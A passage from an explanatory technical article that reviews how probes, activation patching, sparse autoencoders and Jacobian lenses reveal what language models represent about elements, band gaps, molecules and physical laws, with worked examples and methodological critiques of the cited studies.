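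They also tested whether the states contain properties that the prompt does not ask about, for example by training a probe for one property on prompts that ask for another. These probes worked throughout the model. Around the middle layers, they outperformed probes on the element's own token, which comes before the prompt names any property. Beyond about 60 percent of the depth, they fell behind, and the properties the prompt did ask for became the easiest to read. So a probe for an unmentioned property, such as the role of dislocations in a question about drawn wire, is most likely to work in the middle layers.

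All of these scores depend on how Lei and Cooper divided their prompts. They used five-fold cross-validation but do not specify, in the article or in their code's README, *LLM knowledge representation*, whether all the prompts about an element stayed in one fold. The results give conflicting evidence. Among the first 50 elements, groups 3 to 12 have only two members each, such as copper and silver in group 11. If whole elements had been assigned to folds at random, both members of some groups would have landed in the same test fold, leaving the probe no training example of those groups. It would then have been unable to classify about four of the 50 elements correctly, on average, so a final-layer accuracy of about 1.0 suggests that prompts about the same element were in different folds. But if the probe had trained on other prompts about each test element, it should probably have scored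 higher than 0.6 in the middle layers, where prompts about the same element cluster so tightly.

The scores are good evidence that the hidden states identify the element. It will remain uncertain whether the same probes would correctly place an element absent from their training data until someone repeats the analysis with whole elements held out.

### Computing the state of an element the map has not seen

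In a second experiment, Lei and Cooper held out whole elements and tested whether Llama's hidden states arrange the elements in a spiral. Chemists sometimes draw the periodic table this way instead of as a grid, with atomic number increasing along the spiral and elements of the same group lining up on successive turns.

They first gave each element three coordinates. If r is its atomic number and g its group, the angle is θ = 2πg/18, because the table has 18 groups, and the coordinates are

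(r cos θ, r sin θ, r)

Magnesium has atomic number 12 and belongs to group 2, so its angle is 40 degrees and its coordinates are (9.2, 7.7, 12). Calcium, also in group 2, is at (15.3, 12.9, 20), in the same direction but further out and higher. The elements form a spiral that widens as it rises.

To test magnesium, Lei and Cooper left it out and used the other 49 elements. They compressed each layer-20 hidden state to 30 numbers and fitted a linear probe to predict the three coordinates from these numbers. They then ran the probe backwards, starting from the average state of the 49 elements. They calculated the change that would move its coordinates to (9.2, 7.7, 12), added it, and reversed the compression. This gave them a full hidden state for magnesium, computed without any real magnesium state.

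Finally, they used a form of activation patching. They gave the 70B model the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element", replaced the last token's state at layer 20 with the computed one, and let the model continue. The prompt names no element, so any information about magnesium had to come from the patch. If the model's own arrangement of the elements resembled the spiral, it should write 12 or a number close to it.

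The patch in a sense contains the right answer, because r is one of the coordinates. The experiment therefore tests whether the assumed shape is close enough to the model's own arrangement for the later layers to read a computed state correctly, not whether the model has learned the atomic number of magnesium.

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, an earlier version of the study, list the results for ten arrangements, including these seven:

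| Assumed arrangement | Answers within 2 of the true number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Spiral on a cone | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral of constant width | 70% | 0.76 |
| Grid of atomic number, group and period | 48% | 0.81 |
| Straight line by atomic number | 38% | 0.89 |
| Constant-width spiral with the group angles shuffled | 20% | 0.64 |
| Straight line with the atomic numbers shuffled | 10% | 0.01 |
| Spiral on a cone, with plain numbers instead of elements | 48% | −0.49 |

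Shuffling the atomic numbers reduced the result to chance, since always guessing 25 would be within 2 for five of the 50 elements, or 10 percent. Shuffling only the angles is the more informative control because it leaves every atomic number correct. It still lowered the share of elements within 2 from 70 to 20 percent, below the 38 percent for a straight line with no angles. The model's states therefore depend on an element's group in a way that the true angles capture.

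The evidence for a spiral in particular is weaker. The straight line had the highest R² because it made fewer large errors. The spirals got a few elements badly wrong but most nearly right, and they placed more elements within 2 of the right number than the line did. Lei and Cooper prefer to count the elements placed within 2 because the model's internal distances between numbers are unreliable over longer gaps. Its representation of 10, for example, is closer to that of 40 than to that of 21. This argument is reasonable, but the ranking of the shapes depends on it.

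The difference between the two spirals is one element out of 50. Lei and Cooper also chose layer 20 after testing the patch at each layer with the conical spiral, which may have slightly favoured that shape.

The control with plain numbers tests whether language models arrange all numbers in a spiral, whether or not they refer to elements. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, an older open-weight model, represents integers as a helix. Lei and Cooper point out that this helix repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, as expected from decimal notation, and has no prominent repeat at 18. They ran a test on the numbers 1 to 50 with the prompt "In numbers, the Arabic numeral for number", and 48 percent of the answers were within 2 of the correct number. They describe this as poor performance, and the negative R² shows that some answers were far off. But 48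 percent is well above chance, so part of the success with elements probably comes from how the model represents numbers. The remaining difference of 12 answers out of 50 is the evidence that chemistry adds something.

Even a clear spiral wouldn't show that the model represents the electron shells that make the properties of elements repeat. *Recreation of the Periodic Table with an Unsupervised Machine Learning Algorithm* (2019) describes an unsupervised algorithm that also placed the elements along a spiral on a cone, with a few out of order, such as chromium and manganese. Text may contain enough regularity to produce the same result. For example, sodium and potassium appear in similar sentences because chemists use them in similar ways. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) mentions the periodic-table spiral among several such shapes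 and cites an argument that they arise from how often words occur together. On this account, Llama does organise the elements along a spiral, but the spiral comes from patterns in what people have written about them.

### Band gaps and dielectric constants

Textbooks list the properties of the elements, so a model can memorise them. Compounds are a harder test because there are far too many of them to do this. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti, 2026) evaluated 25 language models in more than 200 configurations, some as released and some after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Two of the four tasks had words as answers. In one, the models named one of seven crystal systems from a chemical formula, and in the other they completed facts from a database that links materials to properties and uses. The remaining two tasks required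 a number from the formula alone, either the band gap or the dielectric constant, which measures how strongly a material polarises in an electric field and so how much charge a capacitor made with it can store.

Fine-tuning helped on all four tasks. The best model improved from a few percent to 68 percent on the database facts, and from at most 39 percent to 66 percent on crystal systems. For band gaps, the best RMSE without fine-tuning was 1.3 electronvolts (eV), from GPT-4.1. After fine-tuning, Llama 3 70B reached 0.70 eV and GPT-4.1-mini reached 0.71 eV. Size mattered little among fine-tuned models with at least about 7 billion parameters. These models date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may do better.

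The gains on the database task may have little to do with physics. Accuracy after fine-tuning depended strongly on how often the correct answer had appeared as an answer in the training examples, and hardly at all on how often the material in the question had appeared. Venugopal and colleagues infer that the model only associates the name "lead zirconate titanate" with words about piezoelectricity, and has no representation of why the material is piezoelectric (produces a voltage under pressure). The pattern fits this explanation, but they did not test it by probing hidden states for that task.

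They also asked each question ten times and measured how much the answers varied. Their measure, response entropy, is

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of the ten runs that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give zero, and ten different ones give the maximum. On the tasks with words as answers, models without fine-tuning varied a lot and were usually wrong, and fine-tuning made them both more consistent and more accurate. An engineer could use disagreement between runs as a warning there.

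This warning fails for numerical answers. Before fine-tuning, models often repeated the same precise but wrong value. After fine-tuning, the values were better, but some models became more consistent and others less. The entropy of GPT-4o's band gap answers roughly doubled, while that of Zephyr-7B's fell by 92 percent. Part of the problem is that entropy treats 1.50 and 1.51 eV as being as different as 0 and 8 eV. Even so, getting 2.3 eV from a model ten times out of ten is no more reason to believe the figure than getting it once.

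Venugopal and colleagues then probed three of the fine-tuned open-weight models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, to test whether their hidden states yielded more accurate values than their written answers. They took the last token's state at every layer and trained three kinds of probe on it: ridge regression and neural networks with one and two hidden layers. For band gaps, probes on middle layers matched or beat the written answers in all three models and with all three kinds of probe. The written answers had an RMSE of 0.96 eV for Llama 3 8B and 0.90 eV for a version of Mistral 7B. They think the models hold more information about the band gap than their written answers convey, and they call this the "LLM head bottleneck", after the final part of the network, which turns a hidden state into a choice of token.

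The probe may also have a lower error because it is trained to minimise squared error. Suppose that, given only a formula, the model assigns equal probability to the compound being a metal with no gap and a semiconductor with a gap of 2 eV. A written answer will usually be one of the two, and its RMSE over many such compounds will be 1.4 eV. A ridge probe will predict 1 eV every time, which is never correct but gives an RMSE of 1.0 eV without any extra information. Venugopal and colleagues took the most common of ten written answers, which does not correct for this. Averaging a larger number of more varied answers would be a fairer comparison.

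The probes were also applied after fine-tuning on about 31,000 compounds with known band gaps, so they show what a model encodes after that training. Probing the original model could give a quite different result. Fine-tuning on band gaps also cut GPT-4.1's error on dielectric constants from 16 to 7.9. Venugopal and colleagues take this as a sign that the two tasks share a representation of composition, but the model may instead have learned only to reply with a number of a sensible size.

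### Why the dielectric probes did worse

For dielectric constants, the result reversed. The probes had an RMSE of about 6 to 7, against 2.3 for the written answers, and no layer, model or type of probe matched the written answers. The dataset had only 4,870 compounds, compared with 38,644 for band gaps, so a shortage of examples was a likely explanation. Venugopal and colleagues tested this by thinning out the band-gap data until its density and distribution matched the dielectric data. The band-gap probes still did about as well as the written answers.

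The errors came mainly from unusual materials. Most of the dielectric constants are low, but some reach about 100. When Venugopal and colleagues kept only compounds within half a standard deviation of the mean, the probe's error was 0.9 times that of the text for Llama 2 7B, 1.3 times for Mistral 7B and 1.6 times for Llama 3 8B. The ratio rose steadily as they included more extreme compounds, reaching between 2.4 and 3.8 for those within three standard deviations.

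RMSE exaggerates this kind of failure. The test set was a fifth of the data, 974 compounds. If a probe predicted 10 for one compound whose true value is 100 and got the other 973 exactly right, its RMSE would be 2.9, which is worse than the RMSE of the written answers. A median error, or a probe for the logarithm of the dielectric constant, would show how well the states describe ordinary compounds.

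Venugopal and colleagues suggest that the scientific literature covers dielectric constants less systematically than band gaps, so models form a less accessible representation of them. Their results don't test this directly, but they do show that a probing result for one property does not carry over to another, even in the same model. The failure at very high dielectric constants is also a problem for engineers, who want such materials for small capacitors.

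### An error of 0.70 eV in practice

How much an error of 0.70 eV matters depends on the use. A solar cell made from a single absorbing material works best with a band gap between roughly 1.1 and 1.6 eV. A smaller gap produces too little voltage, and a larger one lets too much sunlight pass through unused. The best fine-tuned model's typical error is larger than this entire 0.5 eV range.

Suppose this model predicts 1.35 eV for a compound, the middle of the window. If its errors follow a bell curve and all band gaps in this region are equally common, the true value lies inside the window about 28 percent of the time. Raising that to 90 percent would require an RMSE of about 0.15 eV. Predictions for light-emitting diodes need to be at least as accurate, since the photon energies of red and blue light differ by about 0.7 eV.

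The model may still be useful for a first screening, since it can probably separate likely insulators from likely metals and takes little compute to run. An overall RMSE doesn't measure how well it would do in the band-gap range that matters for solar cells, because the dataset runs from 0 to 8 eV and the errors may be unevenly spread. Researchers screening for solar cell materials should report how many compounds in that range the model or probe finds, and how many it wrongly includes.

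The labels can also be wrong, because the band gaps in this dataset come from density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method whose standard versions tend to underestimate them. For silicon, they give about 0.6 eV instead of 1.1 eV. A probe that reproduced these values would reject silicon as a solar-cell material, even though most solar panels are made with it. Probing can't reveal this error because the training and test labels share it.

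### What a good score leaves unproved

Even when a probe passes every control, the model may not rely on the information the probe finds, according to Mechanistic Validity's guide *E02 — Linear Probe*. If Venugopal and colleagues are right about the bottleneck, the band-gap result is an example, because the probe finds information that the model does not fully use in its written answer. Lei and Cooper's patching experiment goes further, since their computed states changed what the model wrote. But they asked only for the atomic number, and did not check whether a state computed for magnesium would also make the model treat the unnamed element as a metal that burns in air.

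Probes also miss some of the mistakes engineers most need to know about, such as unit errors. A probe trained on labels in electronvolts predicts in electronvolts, so it can score well even if the model confuses electronvolts with joules whenever it writes an answer.

A probe trained on a list of compounds does not test whether the model represents relations between them. Gallium arsenide has a band gap of 1.42 eV at room temperature, and replacing 30 percent of the gallium with aluminium raises it to about 1.8 eV. A probe could predict both values well because both materials appeared in the model's training text. Counterfactual prompts that differ only in aluminium content are needed to test whether the model represents the effect of adding aluminium.

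## Finding chemical and materials concepts with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders train without labels, so they are better suited than probes to finding out which concepts a model uses when it processes text about an alloy or a molecule. A probe can only detect a concept that the researcher has chosen beforehand.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder has to do this with only a few active features at a time. The common TopK version consists of an encoder and a decoder:

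z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the hidden state. The encoder computes an activation for every feature, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. Each feature also has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies the directions of the active features by their activations and adds them up, which gives the rebuilt state x̂. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise the reconstruction loss, the sum of the squared differences between the two states:

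L = ‖x − x̂‖²

A sparse autoencoder usually has several times as many features as the hidden state has numbers. This fits the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than there are numbers in the hidden state, which can work if only a few concepts occur at once.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the autoencoder has four features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The encoder uses the same directions, the constants are zero and k is 1. For the state (3, 4), the four activations are 3, 4, 5 and 0. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the loss is zero.

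A researcher names each feature by looking at the prompts that activate it. If the third feature is strongest on prompts about creep, annealing and melting, the researcher might label it "high temperature". If the feature with direction (1, 0) responds to steel, copper and brass, "metal" would be a reasonable label.

A prompt about hot steel might combine 2 units of "metal" with 3 units of "high temperature", giving the state (3.8, 2.4). The activations are then 3.8, 2.4, 4.2 and −1.6. TopK keeps only "high temperature" and rebuilds the state as (2.52, 3.36), with a loss of 2.56. It drops "metal", although the prompt is about a metal. A larger k, with an encoder that accounts for the overlap between the two directions, could recover both. But if k is too large, each state combines too many features to interpret easily.

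### Training on molecules

Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders on chemical language models, which process molecules written as text. In the usual notation, SMILES, ethanol is CCO and benzene is c1ccccc1. Digits show where a ring closes, and parentheses mark branches. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, studied MolFormer, a model often used to predict molecular properties. Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SMI-TED, an IBM model that compresses a molecule into a single list of numbers and can turn the list back into SMILES. Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, trained their own family of molecule generators, NovoMolGen, and applied sparse autoencoders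 to them as one part of a larger study.

| Study | Model | Features | Active at once | Chemical labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenneth and colleagues | MolFormer | 3,072 per layer | 128 | About 5,000 patterns of atoms and groups | Features gave the best predictions on 16 of 21 drug-related tasks |
| Cohen and colleagues | SMI-TED | 6,144 | 80 | 14 functional groups | Best feature beat best neuron on all 14 |
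| Balaji and colleagues | NovoMolGen, 32 million parameters | 8,192 | About 2 percent | 10 functional groups | Probes on features beat probes on neurons for 7 of 10 |

A functional group is a small arrangement of atoms, such as a hydroxyl (OH), that gives the molecules containing it similar chemical behaviour. Here, a neuron is one of the numbers in the hidden state.

The choice of layer affects which concepts an autoencoder finds. Kenneth and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each of five layers. Features in the early layers mostly tracked single atoms and positions in the string. In layers 6 and 9 of 12, more features responded to an atom in a particular setting, such as a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. The model seems to build larger groups from these pieces. It represents an amide with features for C=O and C–N, and a carboxylic acid with the same C=O feature and one for C–O.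 Features for whole groups did not become clearly more common in later layers, although the researchers had expected them to.

Cohen and colleagues chose k, the number of active features, by comparing how well the autoencoder rebuilt the hidden states at different values. With k set to 80, it captured about 97.2 percent of the variance. Doubling k to 160 raised this only to 98.7 percent, so they kept 80.

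Some features, called dead features, never activate after training. Researchers often add a term to the loss to discourage them. They can ignore dead features in the rest of the analysis, but can easily mistake a rare feature for a dead one. When Cohen and colleagues ran 10,000 drug-like molecules through SMI-TED, only 2,501 of the 6,144 features activated. Some of the other 3,643 may respond to chemistry that drug-like molecules seldom contain.

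### Matching features to chemical labels

Software can search a molecule for any pattern of atoms and bonds, so chemists can label millions of molecules automatically. Researchers compare these labels with a feature's activity using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fall on the labelled group, and recall is the share of the labelled groups that activate the feature.

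Kenneth and colleagues selected up to 64 candidate features for each of their patterns and tried seven activation thresholds, which gives as many as two million combinations per layer. Some of these will match a pattern well by chance, so they kept the matches with an F1 of at least 0.5 on about 250,000 molecules and tested them again on another 250,000.

Cohen and colleagues reported only the highest F1 for each functional group, from the best feature on the best of five test folds. For nitrates, which occur in 0.1 percent of molecules, the best feature scored 1.000 and the best neuron 0.056. Choosing the best of thousands of features on the best of five folds will inflate scores, particularly for rare groups, so this is weaker evidence for a nitrate feature than it appears. Several scores are simple fractions, such as 2/3 for cyanamides and peroxides and 4/7 for a phosphoric acid group,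 which suggests that those test folds contained very few examples.

For common chemical groups, a detector can get a high F1 score without distinguishing between molecules. Alkyl carbon occurs in 88.3 percent of molecules, so a detector that marks it as present in every molecule would have an F1 of 0.938. The best neuron scored 0.938 and the best feature 0.945. A study should report this baseline next to every score.

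A model may represent a concept even if no single feature scores well for it, because a larger dictionary can divide the concept among several features. Cohen and colleagues mention this effect, called feature splitting, as a subject for future work. Suppose a small autoencoder has one feature for carbides, and a larger one trained on the same model has separate features for titanium, tungsten and iron carbides. If each type makes up a third of the carbides in the test set, the titanium carbide feature has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/3, so its F1 for "carbide" is 0.5. Researchers should therefore train dictionaries of several sizes and test groups of related features together before concluding that a concept is missing.

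### Comparison with neurons and probes

The best single neuron is a weak baseline. If the model spreads information about nitrates over many neurons, no single neuron will detect them well, but a supervised probe that uses all 768 values might. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they need stronger baselines. None of the three studies compares a single feature with a probe on the whole hidden state for the same functional group.

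Balaji and colleagues trained one probe on all 8,192 autoencoder features and another on all 512 neurons. The features gave a higher F1 for seven of the ten chemical groups, with the largest gain, 0.034, for anilines (0.986 against 0.952). The neurons scored higher by 0.003 or less for benzene rings, aromatic nitrogen and tertiary amines. Balaji and colleagues call the gain modest, and some of it may come from giving the feature probe 16 times as many inputs. An untrained autoencoder of the same size would be a useful control for this. The test molecules also came from the pool of about 21,000 that the autoencoder had trained on, so the result doesn't show how well the features work on molecules the autoencoder hasn't seen.

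Results for more complex properties are similar. Cohen and colleagues predicted mitochondrial toxicity for 3,742 molecules and got almost the same score from the features (0.606) as from the neurons (0.603). They argue that the features are more compact because only 19 were statistically significant, compared with 213 neurons. However, there were more features than molecules, so ordinary significance tests are unreliable. A 5 percent threshold would normally flag about 300 of the 6,144 features by chance.

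Kenneth and colleagues got their best results with features on 16 of 21 tasks, but the margin was often smaller than the variation between runs. In predicting mutagenicity, the tendency of a molecule to damage DNA, features scored 0.82 and neurons 0.81. Neurons were clearly better at predicting how long a drug stays in the body, with an error of 19.7 compared with 25.6 for features.

### Known and unknown concepts

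Larger tests on general language models favour supervised probes. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise two. Kantamneni and colleagues ran 113 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on sparse-autoencoder features did no better than those trained on the hidden states, even when examples were scarce or labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, and four simpler methods, including an ordinary probe and a direct question to a language model, detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Partly in response to such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

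Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that they concern the wrong task. A researcher who can already name the concept can label examples and train a probe. An autoencoder also discards some of the information in the hidden state, which puts it at a disadvantage. They think autoencoders are more useful for listing candidate concepts when nobody knows which one matters. In one of their examples, researchers selected the autoencoder features that predicted how many readers clicked on news headlines and turned these into hypotheses. Human raters found the hypotheses more helpful than those from other methods. Peng and colleagues also note that newer work reports better results for autoencoders on known concepts.

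In the mutagenicity test, Kenneth and colleagues fitted a linear model to the autoencoder's features and examined the three with the largest coefficients. These responded to nitro groups, azides and bonds between nitrogen atoms. Chemists already associate all three with mutagenicity, though the autoencoder was not trained to find them. However, these features only partly explain the predictions. Removing them barely changed the accuracy, which fell substantially only when 512 or more features were removed.

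Cohen and colleagues report a more surprising feature, which activated strongly for three compounds that act on opioid receptors. Two are close relatives, but the third has a rather different structure. The substructure that all three share also occurs in 247 other molecules, so it can't explain the feature by itself. But the researchers searched thousands of features for the one whose molecules shared the most biological targets, and with only three molecules, the match could easily be a coincidence. A convincing test would use the feature to pick out new compounds and then measure whether they bind to the receptors.

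The argument for using sparse autoencoders for discovery is reasonable, but these chemistry studies mostly rediscover known concepts. Dong and colleagues found that language models often explain a strengthening mechanism correctly and then get the particle size wrong. The reason isn't obvious, so a materials researcher could use a sparse autoencoder to look for features that are more active when the size is wrong. Some would be more active by chance, so any promising feature would need testing on new alloys. Once the researcher can describe the concept, labelling examples and training a probe is probably the better way to measure it.

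### From molecules to crystals and alloys

The training method carries over to materials unchanged, because an autoencoder needs only hidden states. Some labels also carry over, since software can calculate a crystal's composition, symmetry and the dimensions of its repeating unit. *Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates for Material Generation* (2026) describes a supervised test with such labels on MACE, a model that predicts the forces between atoms. A small network recovered information about all three properties from MACE's internal features, most easily about composition.

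Other labels are harder to produce:

- **Periodic crystals.** A crystal has no natural beginning or end, and files can describe the same one with different repeating units or with the atoms in a different order. This matters because Kenneth and colleagues found that rewriting a molecule in another valid order disturbed MolFormer's features more than errors that made the string invalid. A feature for a crystal structure should stay the same when only the description changes.
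- **Composition ranges.** A molecule either contains a nitro group or doesn't, but the aluminium content of an alloy can take any value. If the researcher defines "aluminium-rich" as above 30 percent, alloys with 29 and 31 percent get opposite labels. It makes more sense to test whether the feature's activation changes steadily with the aluminium content.
- **Defects.** An ordinary crystal file describes a perfect repeating unit. It leaves out dislocations, grain boundaries and the occasional missing atom, even though these may determine the strength.
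- **Processing history.** This usually appears only in the accompanying text, and the wording varies. One paper may say that an aluminium alloy was "solution treated, quenched and artificially aged", while another just writes "T6".

Protein researchers have an advantage here because they can match features to expert labels in databases such as UniProt. *PairSAE* (2026) cites several sparse-autoencoder studies of protein models and one of a genome model. A brief literature search in October 2026 found no such study of a model built for crystals or alloys, though some may exist. The nearest result was *Robust and Interpretable Adaptation of Equivariant Materials Foundation Models via Sparsity-promoting Fine-tuning* (2026), which applies sparsity when fine-tuning a materials model but does not use a sparse autoencoder.

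Researchers can also look for materials concepts in general language models, where they often rely on automatic labels for features. Peng and colleagues describe the usual procedure. A language model compares texts that strongly activate a feature with texts that don't, and writes a description of what the first group has in common. To check the description, a language model marks which texts in another set contain the concept, and the researcher compares these marks with the feature's activations.

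A feature's label can fit its examples and still be too broad to use. Neuronpedia lists a feature from layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B with the automatic label "scientific language related to physics, chemistry, and materials science", followed by a mention of how materials behave at different temperatures. A second automatic label is just "physics and scientific research". The feature comes from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward component's output from its input.

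This feature is active on 2.274 percent of tokens. About 12 of the dictionary's 16,384 features are active on an average token, so this one is active roughly 30 times as often as the average feature. The words it promotes most include "specific", "Commissioner" and "Specifically", none of which is clearly related to materials science. It may respond to technical writing in general.

An engineer who searched for "temperature" and "materials" could find this feature and take it as evidence that the model represents thermal behaviour. To check, the engineer could compare the feature's activity on a paragraph about the thermal expansion of steel, a news story about steel prices and a technical paragraph about galaxies. If the feature is as active on the galaxy paragraph as on the thermal expansion paragraph, its label should not mention materials.

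## Testing whether hidden states follow physical laws

In a July 2026 study of Gemma 4 E4B, Buehler tested 60 physical laws with counterfactual prompt pairs. He also used two simpler methods, reading words from the hidden states and checking which states lie close together. The second of these produced a pattern that looked like physical knowledge but had another explanation.

### Two ways to read words from a hidden state

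A vocabulary readout needs no labels, because it reuses the part of the model that turns the final hidden state into words. The direct readout, usually called the logit lens, applies this part to a middle layer:

direct readout(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the hidden state and norm rescales it. W_U is the model's own table of weights, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the rescaled state by a row gives that token's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

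This readout works well only if the numbers in a middle-layer state mean the same thing as those in the final state. *U-Space* (2026) explains that the formula treats the layers in between as if they left the state unchanged. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises what earlier researchers found when this assumption failed. States drift further apart the more layers separate them. The readout is biased towards some tokens and unreliable in early layers, and on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, it fails entirely.

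Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to correct for these changes. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final state per unit of a small change in the j-th number of the middle state. For layer ℓ, the lens uses the average

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

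where t is the position of the token whose state the researcher reads, and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. The readout is then

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every state as it is, this becomes the direct readout.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has two words, "diffusion" with the weights (1, 0) and "fracture" with the weights (0, 1). Ignoring the rescaling, the direct readout of the middle-layer state (1, 3) scores "diffusion" at 1 and "fracture" at 3. But if the later layers swap the two numbers, J_ℓ also swaps them, giving (3, 1). The Jacobian lens then ranks "diffusion" first, as the model would. In a real model, the later layers are much more complicated, and J_ℓ only approximates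 what they do.

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over many prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with how it uses the concept in that prompt. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens ranked "halfway" and "done" highly, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. When a prompt contained only a protein's sequence, the lens showed the protein's biological function.

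The tuned lens, an older method, instead trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that it tends to skip ahead to the final answer when the prompt involves an unstated step. For the earlier question about drawn wire, it might show "stronger" when the researcher is looking for "dislocation".

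Averaging can also hide effects that vary across contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines the lens on sequences from an artificial source with three hidden variables. The lens weights each variable by the product of three factors: the strength of its effect, how well the effect persists at later positions, and how consistent it is across contexts. The last factor is a problem when testing for physical laws. Grain size, for example, has opposite effects on yield strength and creep life, which would partly cancel in an average over many contexts. The lens might therefore show that the model is processing grain size without showing how grain size affects the answer.

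### Choices that affect a readout

The choice of layer matters for the Jacobian lens too. Gurnee and colleagues found that its readouts were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model, and mainly showed the next token in the last few layers. *U-Space* fixes the layer in advance at two-thirds of the model's depth for every model and experiment, which avoids a search for the best-looking layer.

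Technical terms are also hard to score because both readouts rank single tokens. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, looks for the first token of each important word in a name. It counts a hit if that token is in the top 100 (at most 0.08 percent of the vocabulary) and subtracts the hit rate for an unrelated control name. It also drops tokens that two of the names share. In a materials study, a hit on "grain" couldn't distinguish "grain growth" from "grain boundary".

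The control is useful because some technical words may rank highly in any technical text. Suppose "diffusion" reaches the readout's top 100 in 40 percent of prompts about diffusion and 35 percent of prompts about fracture. The topic then raises the rate by only 5 percentage points.

A lens also has to match the exact version of the model. *Silent Dissent* considered a Gemma lens on Neuronpedia, but that lens came from the base model, before its training to follow instructions. The study therefore fitted a new lens to the instruction-tuned version, using 100 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The lens that solarkyle published for Gemma 4 E4B also comes from 100 WikiText prompts, a tenth as many as Gurnee and colleagues used. Fitting is practical partly because J_ℓ maps to the final hidden state instead of the vocabulary. According to *an exploration of the j lens*,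 a post on the forum LessWrong, a Gemma model's final hidden state has about 5,000 numbers, while its output over the vocabulary has about 200,000.

### Naming the mechanism from a list of words

Buehler used both readouts on 50 held-out descriptions of materials. He fitted three Jacobian lenses independently, and they reproduced one another's rankings of concepts. This makes it unlikely that the rankings depend on the particular text used to fit one lens, but it doesn't rule out errors that all three lenses share, such as those from averaging or from splitting technical terms into tokens. Buehler has released his lenses on Hugging Face, so other researchers could compare them with solarkyle's.

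He then tested whether the words from the readouts were enough to identify the physical mechanism. The identification was blinded, and the word sets were "target-free", which presumably means they omitted the mechanism's name. A set might contain "atoms", "migrate" and "concentration" but not "diffusion". The word sets led to the right answer for 9 of 10 mechanism families, compared with an average of one for random guessing. With only ten families, the 95 percent interval for accuracy runs from about 55 to 99.7 percent.

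The result shows that the hidden states contain information about the mechanism, but the descriptions may contain it too. A description of atoms moving from a region of high concentration to one of low concentration already suggests diffusion to anyone who knows the subject. Related words could appear in the readout just because the model tracks the topic. A useful baseline would be to generate a second word list from each description with a simple program that uses only how often words occur together. If these lists also identified nine families, the readouts would add little evidence of physical reasoning.

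A harder test would use descriptions that imply the mechanism without using its vocabulary, such as "A steel bolt carried a steady load of 20 MPa at 600 °C for a year and became 1 percent longer." The load is far below the yield strength, so the bolt must have crept. If "creep" appears near the top of the readout, the model has probably combined the temperature, the load and the time. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the model represents how creep depends on any of them.

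### A grouping with two explanations

Buehler next used 72 other prompts to compare whole hidden states instead of words. States from prompts about the same mechanism lay near each other, as one would expect if the model organised its states by physics.

Buehler then ran what he calls an exact graph audit and found that numerical comparison explained the neighbourhoods equally well. An engineering prompt often contains two numbers, such as an old and a new grain size, and the model has to work out which is larger. If prompts about one mechanism mostly require one kind of comparison and prompts about another require the opposite kind, the hidden states can form the same groups even if they encode no physics.

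This kind of audit starts by turning the states into a graph in which each prompt is a point, joined by a line to its nearest neighbour, the prompt with the most similar state. The researcher labels the points by mechanism and counts how many lines connect points with the same label. For example, if three prompts are about grain refinement, three are about diffusion, and lines connect only prompts about the same mechanism, then all six prompts have a nearest neighbour with the same label.

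To find out how likely this result is by chance, the researcher can try all 20 ways of giving three of the six points one label and the other three another. If the lines form two separate groups of three, only the true labelling and the one that swaps the two names produce six matches, so the probability of a perfect result by chance is 2 in 20, or 10 percent. With 72 prompts, this probability can be far smaller.

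But a small probability shows only that the grouping is real, so the audit also has to repeat the count with other labels. In the example, if all the grain-size prompts contain a falling number and all the diffusion prompts contain a rising temperature, the labels "falling" and "rising" also give six matches out of six. No statistical test on these six prompts can separate the two explanations, because both sets of labels divide the prompts in the same way.

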